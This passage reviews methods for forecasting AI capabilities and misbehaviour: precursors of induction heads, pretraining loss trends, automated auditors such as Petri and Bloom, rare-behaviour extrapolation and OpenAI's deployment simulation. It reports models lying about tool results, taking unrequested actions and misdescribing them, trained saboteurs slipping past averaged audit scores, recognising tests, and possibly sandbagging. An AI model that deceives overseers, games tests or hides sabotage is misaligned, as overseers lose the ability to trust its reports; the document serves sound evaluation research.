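Two kinds of attention head, a component of language models, work together to do this. A previous-token head marks each token with the one that came before it. An induction head then uses those marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Kendiukhov describes a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues of 34 models, in which every model with more than one layer acquired this ability abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The previous-token heads formed first.

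Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used this order to forecast individual training runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, varying only their random starting points. The copying ability appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. In each run, the previous-token head formed first, typically 975 steps before the copying ability, or about 15% of the training time.

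The head formed early in almost exactly the runs where the ability appeared early, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' notice, when the jump was already under way, so a high correlation does not show that a signal comes early enough to be a forecast.

Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on 20 new runs, half with a wider model and half with a different artificial language. For each run, the rule gave a 300-step window in which the ability should appear. The ability appeared within that window in 19 of the 20 runs.

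A warning signal must also not trigger when no ability is about to appear. To test this, Howe trained models on text without any repetition, from which they could not learn to copy. The previous-token head never formed, and there were no false alarms in ten runs. Howe then designed a language in which the previous token was useful for another reason. The head formed even in models that could not learn to copy, and the simple rule gave false alarms in all ten runs. A combined alarm, which also required early signs of copying in the model's output, gave no false alarms in ten runs of either kind.

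The fixed delay of 975 steps did not hold in further tests either. It more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm consistently came at about 84% of the time the ability took to appear. Howe multiplied the time of the alarm by about 1.19, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36, to forecast when the ability would appear. All five runs in a new test fell within that range.

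These experiments differ greatly from the training of frontier models, the most advanced models companies build. Howe trained all the small models on one consumer graphics card and studied a single harmless ability whose precursor researchers already knew. Most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor. A company also trains its largest model only once, so it can't learn the usual delay from similar runs or count false alarms in models that are unable to acquire the ability.

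Howe acknowledges these gaps. Previous-token heads did form before the copying ability in three families of public models with up to about a billion parameters, so the order is not limited to artificial languages. But those models do not include repeated runs of the same design, so they cannot be used to test whether it is predictable when the ability will appear in a given run.

Finding precursors for other abilities will require a better understanding of what happens inside a model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

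### The loss trend changes in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed that AI developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity contains the same information as loss, which is its logarithm.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 models that OpenAI had tested on the same set of its own code, kept out of training. From 2022 to early 2026, their loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year. After the trend changed in February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

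METR's estimate of the ratio ranges from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site. The ratio is high partly because earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but cannot rule it out, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

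If the acceleration is real, it could still be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and benefited from two years of research and unused computing capacity at once. That would produce a steep fall followed by a slowdown. But Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027. Ten months of data after the break are too few to show which account is right.

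Loss also does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, though it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) compares three OpenAI models with losses between 0.902 and 0.904. On an index that combines many capability tests, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored 137, less than o1 and o3.

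Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* identifies an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures, around the time when companies began to use more reinforcement learning and to let models reason at length before answering. A forecaster who followed only pretraining loss would have missed it. In 2026 the reverse happened. Techkoll reports a break in the trend of OpenAI's loss, but no matching break in two capability indexes. METR tentatively explains this by suggesting that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which affects the indexes but not the loss.

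A forecast can depend heavily on which trend it extrapolates. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Loss would take about two years and nine months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the 2022 to 2025 rate, but less than five months at the rate since February 2026. A developer that scheduled its safety work using the old rate could reach the new capabilities more than two years before it was ready.

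Even if forecasters correctly predicted when a model would reach a loss of 0.70, they would not know what it could do at that loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve.

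## Automated searches for unexpected behaviour in language models

Even if nobody can predict which behaviours a new model will have, testers can search for them before release. Fuzzing, which tests software automatically on many generated inputs, is an obvious method to adapt, but two of its parts do not carry over easily. Testers learn little from a neural network's code coverage, because almost every input runs the same code. They also can't rely on crashes to detect failures, because a model can give a dangerous answer without any software fault.

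### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed measuring how thoroughly a set of inputs tests a neural network by its neuron coverage. This is the share of neurons, the network's small computing units, whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one input. For most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

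To check for errors, they compared several networks trained to do the same job, as a tester might compare two versions of an algorithm. If one self-driving network steers left and the others steer right, there is probably an error, and a tester can detect it without labelling the picture. The method misses any mistake that all the networks share.

The search starts from an ordinary picture and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the networks. It then alters the picture in the direction that increases both the networks' disagreement and neuron coverage, and repeats. Users can restrict it to realistic changes, such as different lighting. Across 15 networks it found thousands of errors, about one a second on a laptop. In one case, a network correctly steered left on a picture of a road, but steered right into a guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

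Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, adapted the fuzzing loop to neural networks. Their tool keeps an altered input if it produces new activity inside the network. It treats the outputs of selected neurons as a point in space, and counts an input as new if its point is more than a set distance from all the points already stored. They did not use neuron coverage to decide what was new because it is too easy to maximise. Other researchers had reached nearly 100% coverage with 25 random images of handwritten digits.

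One experiment compressed a digit-reading network by storing its numbers less precisely. The original and compressed versions agreed on all 10,000 standard test images. For 70% of the images it started from, the fuzzer then found a very similar image on which the two versions disagreed, while a random search with the same number of changes found none. Another experiment fuzzed a small language model trained on Shakespeare. In 24 hours, the fuzzer got the model to produce six of ten banned words, while random search got it to produce only one. In each experiment the user had to define the failure beforehand, so the fuzzer could find surprising inputs but not a surprising kind of failure.

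### How well coverage tracks faults

A coverage measure is useful if sets of tests with higher coverage reveal more faults. Several studies found that this does not hold for neuron coverage and its successors. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with robustness, which is roughly how much an input must change before the network's answer changes. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one measure of robustness and no significant correlation with another.

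*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports a small experiment on images altered to fool a network. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 images, a newer and more elaborate coverage measure had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of altered images, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer of the images that caused errors.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) used natural images instead. They grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. Across five networks and four datasets, they found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults.

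The variety of the images was a better guide. Another network turned each image into a list of features, and these lists formed the rows of a matrix V. Variety was measured as det(VVᵀ), the square of the volume that the rows span. Similar images span a small volume, so a high value means a varied set. The calculation does not involve the network under test.

Neuron coverage probably fails because it lacks a property that makes code coverage useful. Testers assume that inputs that run the same code will mostly pass or fail together, so one test can stand in for many. But with a neural network, a tiny change to an image can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

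Coverage-guided searches may still have some value. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) found them less effective than searches that calculate which change to an input is most likely to cause an error. But retraining a network with the second method did not repair the defects that coverage-guided searches had found, which suggests the two methods find different defects.

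### A model that invents the tests

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses a language model, rather than neurons, to determine what counts as new. In its method, automated capability discovery, one model (the "scientist") generates tasks for another (the "subject").

The archive starts with trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist receives a random sample of the tasks found so far and writes a program that defines a new family of tasks, with instructions and a way of scoring the answers. It adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject, then compares the new family with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each remaining task several times. The archive records tasks that the subject consistently solves as capabilities, and those it consistently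 fails as failures.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, at about $0.10 each. Some results surprised the researchers. GPT-4o got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong but solved a 17-clue logic riddle that they could not find online.

About 20% of proposals still counted as new at the end of the run, compared with 27% over the whole run. If we treat that 20% as the probability that the next proposal would be new, the search was far from complete. But the figure depends heavily on which model acts as the scientist. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and GPT-4o still the subject, 5,000 rounds produced 2,873 new tasks, many of them more unusual, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. The number of new tasks therefore partly measures the scientist's inventiveness, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several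 scientists.

They also recruited people online to check the tasks and scores from the GPT-4o run. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and the automated scores mostly agreed with theirs, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 is 1 only if the automated scoring accepts every correct answer and no incorrect ones.) The automated scoring accepted wrong answers more often than it rejected right ones, and agreement was lowest on tasks that people rated very difficult. This is a serious weakness in a search for dangerous capabilities, which are likely to involve tasks that both people and models find hard to judge.

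### Searching for a named behaviour

Testers often already know which behaviour worries them. They can then use a model-written evaluation, in which people name the behaviour and a language model writes the tests, as Ethan Perez and colleagues did in 2022. Models have become fairly reliable at this. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that 88% of the evaluations its agent wrote measured what they were supposed to.

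Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present an open-source tool that automates the whole process in four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, such as self-preservation, and works out how it might appear.
2. It invents scenarios that could bring the behaviour out.
3. It acts out each scenario with the model under test, playing the user and making up the results of any tools that the model uses.
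4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

Bloom's main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. To check this measure, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd traits and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom's scores clearly separated the two for every trait except self-promotion. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. Bloom's result was therefore correct, and the ordinary model had a trait they had not expected.

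The researchers also scored 40 conversations by hand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked the conversations much as the researchers did, with a correlation of 0.86. The next best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison with other judges favours these two models.

Another approach is to train a model specially for the search. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, some of them from the non-profit research lab Transluce, trained "investigator" models to write prompts that bring out a target behaviour. The training also encourages variety, so that an investigator does not keep using one strategy. The investigators made a model state falsehoods 85% of the time. That figure measures how well the search works,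 and ordinary users would see falsehoods much less often.

An investigator agent struggles to learn how to elicit rare behaviours because almost every prompt fails, and the failures don't show which prompts came closer, just as a fuzzer guessing a whole password can't tell when part of its guess is right. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann describes a smoother reward that lets the investigator learn even when the behaviour does not appear. According to Transluce's entry on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, people can describe the behaviour in ordinary language, and the trained agents then write realistic prompts that elicit it.

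### Petri

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, gives the searching model more freedom. Researchers write "seed instructions" that each describe a situation to explore. An auditor model plans an approach and talks to the model under test, inventing users, documents and tools. It can also rewind a conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the conversations on several scales, such as deception and flattery, and people read the ones with the most worrying scores.

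In a first trial with 111 seeds and 14 models, Anthropic saw several models try to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisation they worked for. It already knew that models sometimes did this, but was surprised that some did it even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that familiar story patterns influenced the models more than a consistent wish to prevent harm did.

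An earlier Anthropic agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations at once, found that two copies of Claude Opus 4 very often began to express spiritual bliss when they talked to each other for long enough. Few testers would have thought to look for this behaviour.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the collection to 181 seeds. It found that Grok 4 repeatedly took actions that nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when questioned. Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The third version of Petri includes Bloom. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* lists more than 20 built-in behaviours, though users can still describe their own.

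### Named and unnamed kinds

The methods differ in how much people have to specify beforehand, and so in what can surprise them.

| Method | What people specify | What the search can add |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | A job that several networks do | Inputs on which the networks disagree |
| TensorFuzz | A rule for recognising a failure | Inputs that cause the failure |
| Automated capability discovery | A few trivial tasks to start from | New kinds of task |
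| Investigator models | A behaviour | Prompts that bring it out |
| Bloom | A behaviour | Scenarios in which it appears |
| Petri | Situations and scoring scales | Unplanned behaviour in those situations |

Only automated capability discovery and Petri are designed to find kinds of behaviour that nobody named in advance. Automated capability discovery can find a new skill only if the scientist model can generate a task that requires it. Its tests were also single exchanges of text, so they could not reveal a skill that needs many steps and real tools.

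Petri depends more on people's imagination. Anthropic advises seed writers to brainstorm widely, including about behaviour that only future models might show. During a conversation, the model under test can do something unrelated to the seed's purpose. But the judge's scales cover only named kinds of behaviour, so behaviour that fits none of them will get low scores, and people may never read that conversation.

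A very general scale helps automated searches find unexpected behaviour. Anthropic's internal scales include one for "unprompted bizarre behavior", which lets a judge flag a conversation without saying what kind of problem it contains. People are still better than automated systems at recognising what is interesting. Lu and colleagues had their system write reports of its most surprising findings, but admit that its selection was not as good as their own.

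### Errors by judges and auditors

Researchers can measure how often an auditor misses a behaviour by planting behaviours in models. Anthropic's earlier agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an investigating agent on models with hidden behaviours, and the agent's success varied greatly with the training method used to plant the behaviour.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) blind-tested the audit Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two others without that training. An internal version of Petri then tested all five, using about 700 seeds. Its summary and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs.

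A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then read some of the highest-scoring conversations. Within two hours, he classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the other two. One of those two had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, so a stricter auditor might have raised a false alarm.

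The judge had scored the individual conversations well, but the evidence disappeared when the system averaged thousands of them, because all five models often misbehaved in minor ways. If 20 out of 2,000 conversations contain blatant sabotage and score 1, while the rest average 0.2, the overall average is 0.208, almost the same as without the sabotage. For rare and serious behaviour, the highest scores are more informative than the average. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide, so the test does not show that the audit would catch a model that hides its sabotage.

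A judge can also give the same conversation different scores each time. Gupta and colleagues had each judge score the same conversations five times. The Claude models' scores almost never changed, but GPT-5's often did. Even a consistent judge can be wrong, since it can make the same mistake every time. Petri's judges are often based on the same models as those under test, and may share their biases (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Petri 2.0 reduces this risk by using judges from three companies.

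Bloom's judge is also unsuitable for some questions about capability. It can read a conversation and judge whether the model flattered the user, but Gupta and colleagues warn that it may not be able to tell whether a difficult mathematical solution is right or a program works. Testers often need an oracle that checks the result directly to find out whether a model can do something difficult.

### Behaviour that the test provokes

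An auditor that tries hard to produce a behaviour may create the conditions for it. Anthropic investigated this by removing features from its whistleblowing scenarios one at a time. The models' whistleblowing scores usually fell most when the instructions no longer encouraged them to act independently, with GPT-5's dropping from about 0.25 to below 0.05. Scores also fell when the organisation's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. The original results show that models can blow the whistle, but a user who gives narrower instructions would see this far less often.

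The results also depend on the auditor. One trait in Gupta and colleagues' experiment was becoming more and more cheerful during a conversation. The model with this trait scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, but about six points higher with other auditors.

The opposite problem arises when a model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to make Petri's conversations more realistic by rewriting the seeds and adding a second model that rejects implausible messages from the auditor. For Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs that the model had recognised the test by a median of 47.3%. This figure covers only recognition that appeared in the model's output, often in its written reasoning, so unstated recognition may have fallen by a different amount.

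To make the tests more realistic, the researchers made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious by placing them later in the conversation, among routine material. Some models then took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because they missed the opportunities. A low score can therefore mean that the model declined to misbehave, recognised the test, or didn't notice the opportunity.

Dish, a 2026 addition to Petri, tests a model inside the software that companies use to run it as an agent. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the system instructions and tool descriptions are real, which removes many clues that the situation is artificial. The auditor still makes up the results of most tools, so a model that asks to see a file gets one the auditor invented.

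## Estimating behaviours too rare to show up in tests

An automated auditor such as Petri can show that a model is able to misbehave, but a developer also needs to know how often it will do so in ordinary use, which involves far more queries than any test. Suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful behaviour. The chance of seeing it in 1,000 test queries is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%, but it should appear about ten times in ten million queries in ordinary use.

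Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Running more tests is expensive. By the rule of three, a tester needs three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. The Good-Turing estimate gives only the chance that the next test will show a behaviour not seen before. To forecast a rare behaviour, a developer has to learn more from each test than whether the model passed.

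### Asking the same question again

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, without trying to trick the models. For each request, they first generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 random answers.

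| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

So the chance of a harmful answer was small but above zero for many requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were indistinguishable after a single try but differed by ten percentage points after 10,000 tries.

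### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one random answer to it shows a given behaviour. Measuring this probability can show that a model is getting closer to a behaviour no test has yet produced, just as counting wrong digits can show progress on sums the model still gets wrong. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

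It first gives each test query a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. A higher p gives a higher score. The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, for which high scores satisfy

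ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a and b are constants, with a negative. They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and converting the score back into a probability gives

Q(n) = exp(−exp((ln n + b)/a))

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. It serves as the forecast for the worst of n queries.

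The formula implies that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.001. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it to 3.89, so one query in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability above about 2%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

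Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for harmful information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each chemical and topic. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability that the model being tested would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating any answers. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The longest extrapolation was 900-fold, from 100 queries to 90,000.

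The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which suggests that some of the forecasts outside that range were wrong by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the simpler method made them 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

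The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries would produce the harmful sentence, with one answer per query. That chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce it. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

A fixed sentence is a crude measure of harmful help, because a model can word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

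They also looked at misaligned behaviour in ordinary jobs. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned Claude 3.5 Sonnet roles such as sales or medical assistant, then asked it two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the misaligned option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no test instructions had pushed that probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's choice between two options may also differ from what it does when it can act freely.

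Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since this requires only a slightly longer line on a logarithmic plot. They could not check this because generating that many queries would have cost too much. The main danger is that a rare kind of query behaves differently from the rest. If one user in a million finds an unusually effective kind of request, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly not include it, so the ten highest scores will not reflect it.

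### Measuring small probabilities cheaply

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is slow. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration:

estimated probability = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, xᵢ is the i-th answer, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge model labels that answer harmful and 0 if not. The real model gives that answer with probability p(xᵢ), and the altered copy gives it with probability q(xᵢ).

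Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy does so half the time. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 250 will be harmful, and each will have a weight of about 0.0002. Adding the weights and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the real model's true rate. If the researchers sampled 500 answers from the real model instead, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

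The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works less well if the copy fails in different ways from the real model. If the real model sometimes gives a kind of harmful answer that the copy almost never gives, the sample will usually miss it, making the estimate too low.

Estimates that took less compute allowed Angell and colleagues to check how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most effective of the 25 rewordings. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to what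 will happen when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

A large set of estimates is more useful. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because the second set was only a little over twice as large as the first, and the random split will have put rewordings of the same request in both.

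The technique needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have for commercial models. So far the researchers have tried it only on single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers also have records of how people used their previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these records to forecast a new model's behaviour. OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, cuts each conversation off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grader model then labels the reply. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

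The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, help with violent crime, and lying about the results of tools. For the main test, they used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact.

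OpenAI's June announcement of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered. According to the paper, the team registered forecasts before the release in March, improved the simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published forecasts are the new ones, so the team made them after the release but before seeing the results.

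Some forecasts were close and others were badly wrong, as this selection shows. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

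Across the three models, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behaviour would fall sharply, but it tripled.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The rate should then have matched real use, so any difference had to come from the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and the researchers attribute them mainly to generating the replies with different software from the live service. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed the problem, but these results do not show how much better the next forecasts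 will be.

### Whether the simulation beats simpler forecasts

OpenAI already tests new models on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this method with simulation on disallowed content, using the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremist content. The prompts had produced no such content from any model, so they could not indicate a direction, although the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1.

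The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, which is that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was not more accurate overall (p = 0.66). It was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the other nine.

A developer cannot know beforehand which rates will change, so the good results on the first group do not make up for the poor overall result. But a forecast of no change can never warn of a problem. The simulation gave a useful warning that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools about three times as often, but it was falsely reassuring about calculator hacking. On this evidence, the simulation is worth running as one source of warnings, but a predicted fall in a rate is not a good reason to relax other checks.

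According to OpenAI, it also cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. To estimate how often the one-in-a-million behaviour above occurs, a developer would still need a method like that of Jones or Angell and colleagues. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the resulting bias.

Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts with public data. When Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

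### Models that recognise tests

All of these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 real conversations, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate will be about one in 100,000, and running more tests will only make the developer more confident in that wrong figure.

Recent models are good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from a test or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank them correctly 76% to 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Models may recognise tests less often when nobody asks them to.

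A developer can't rely on a model's answers to show whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and found that each model's internal activity distinguished test questions from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had recognised them as tests. They also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

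Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering models' internal signal for being tested changed how they responded to harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. That finding is only partly reassuring because, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), knowledge of tests picked up in training may make a model act more safely even when it never mentions a test.

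Test-based estimates of how often a model misbehaves can also be too low or too high. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on capability tests.

Realistic prompts reduce the problem. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify several kinds of conversation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. However, this was an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas in a real forecast the new model continues conversations that an older model began.

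Li and colleagues found that such traces persist. In their experiments, conversations written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained after a new model rewrote the last nine messages. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI did.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other tools that change over time. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it mistook the simulated one for it only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the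 researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

### When the forecasts stop applying

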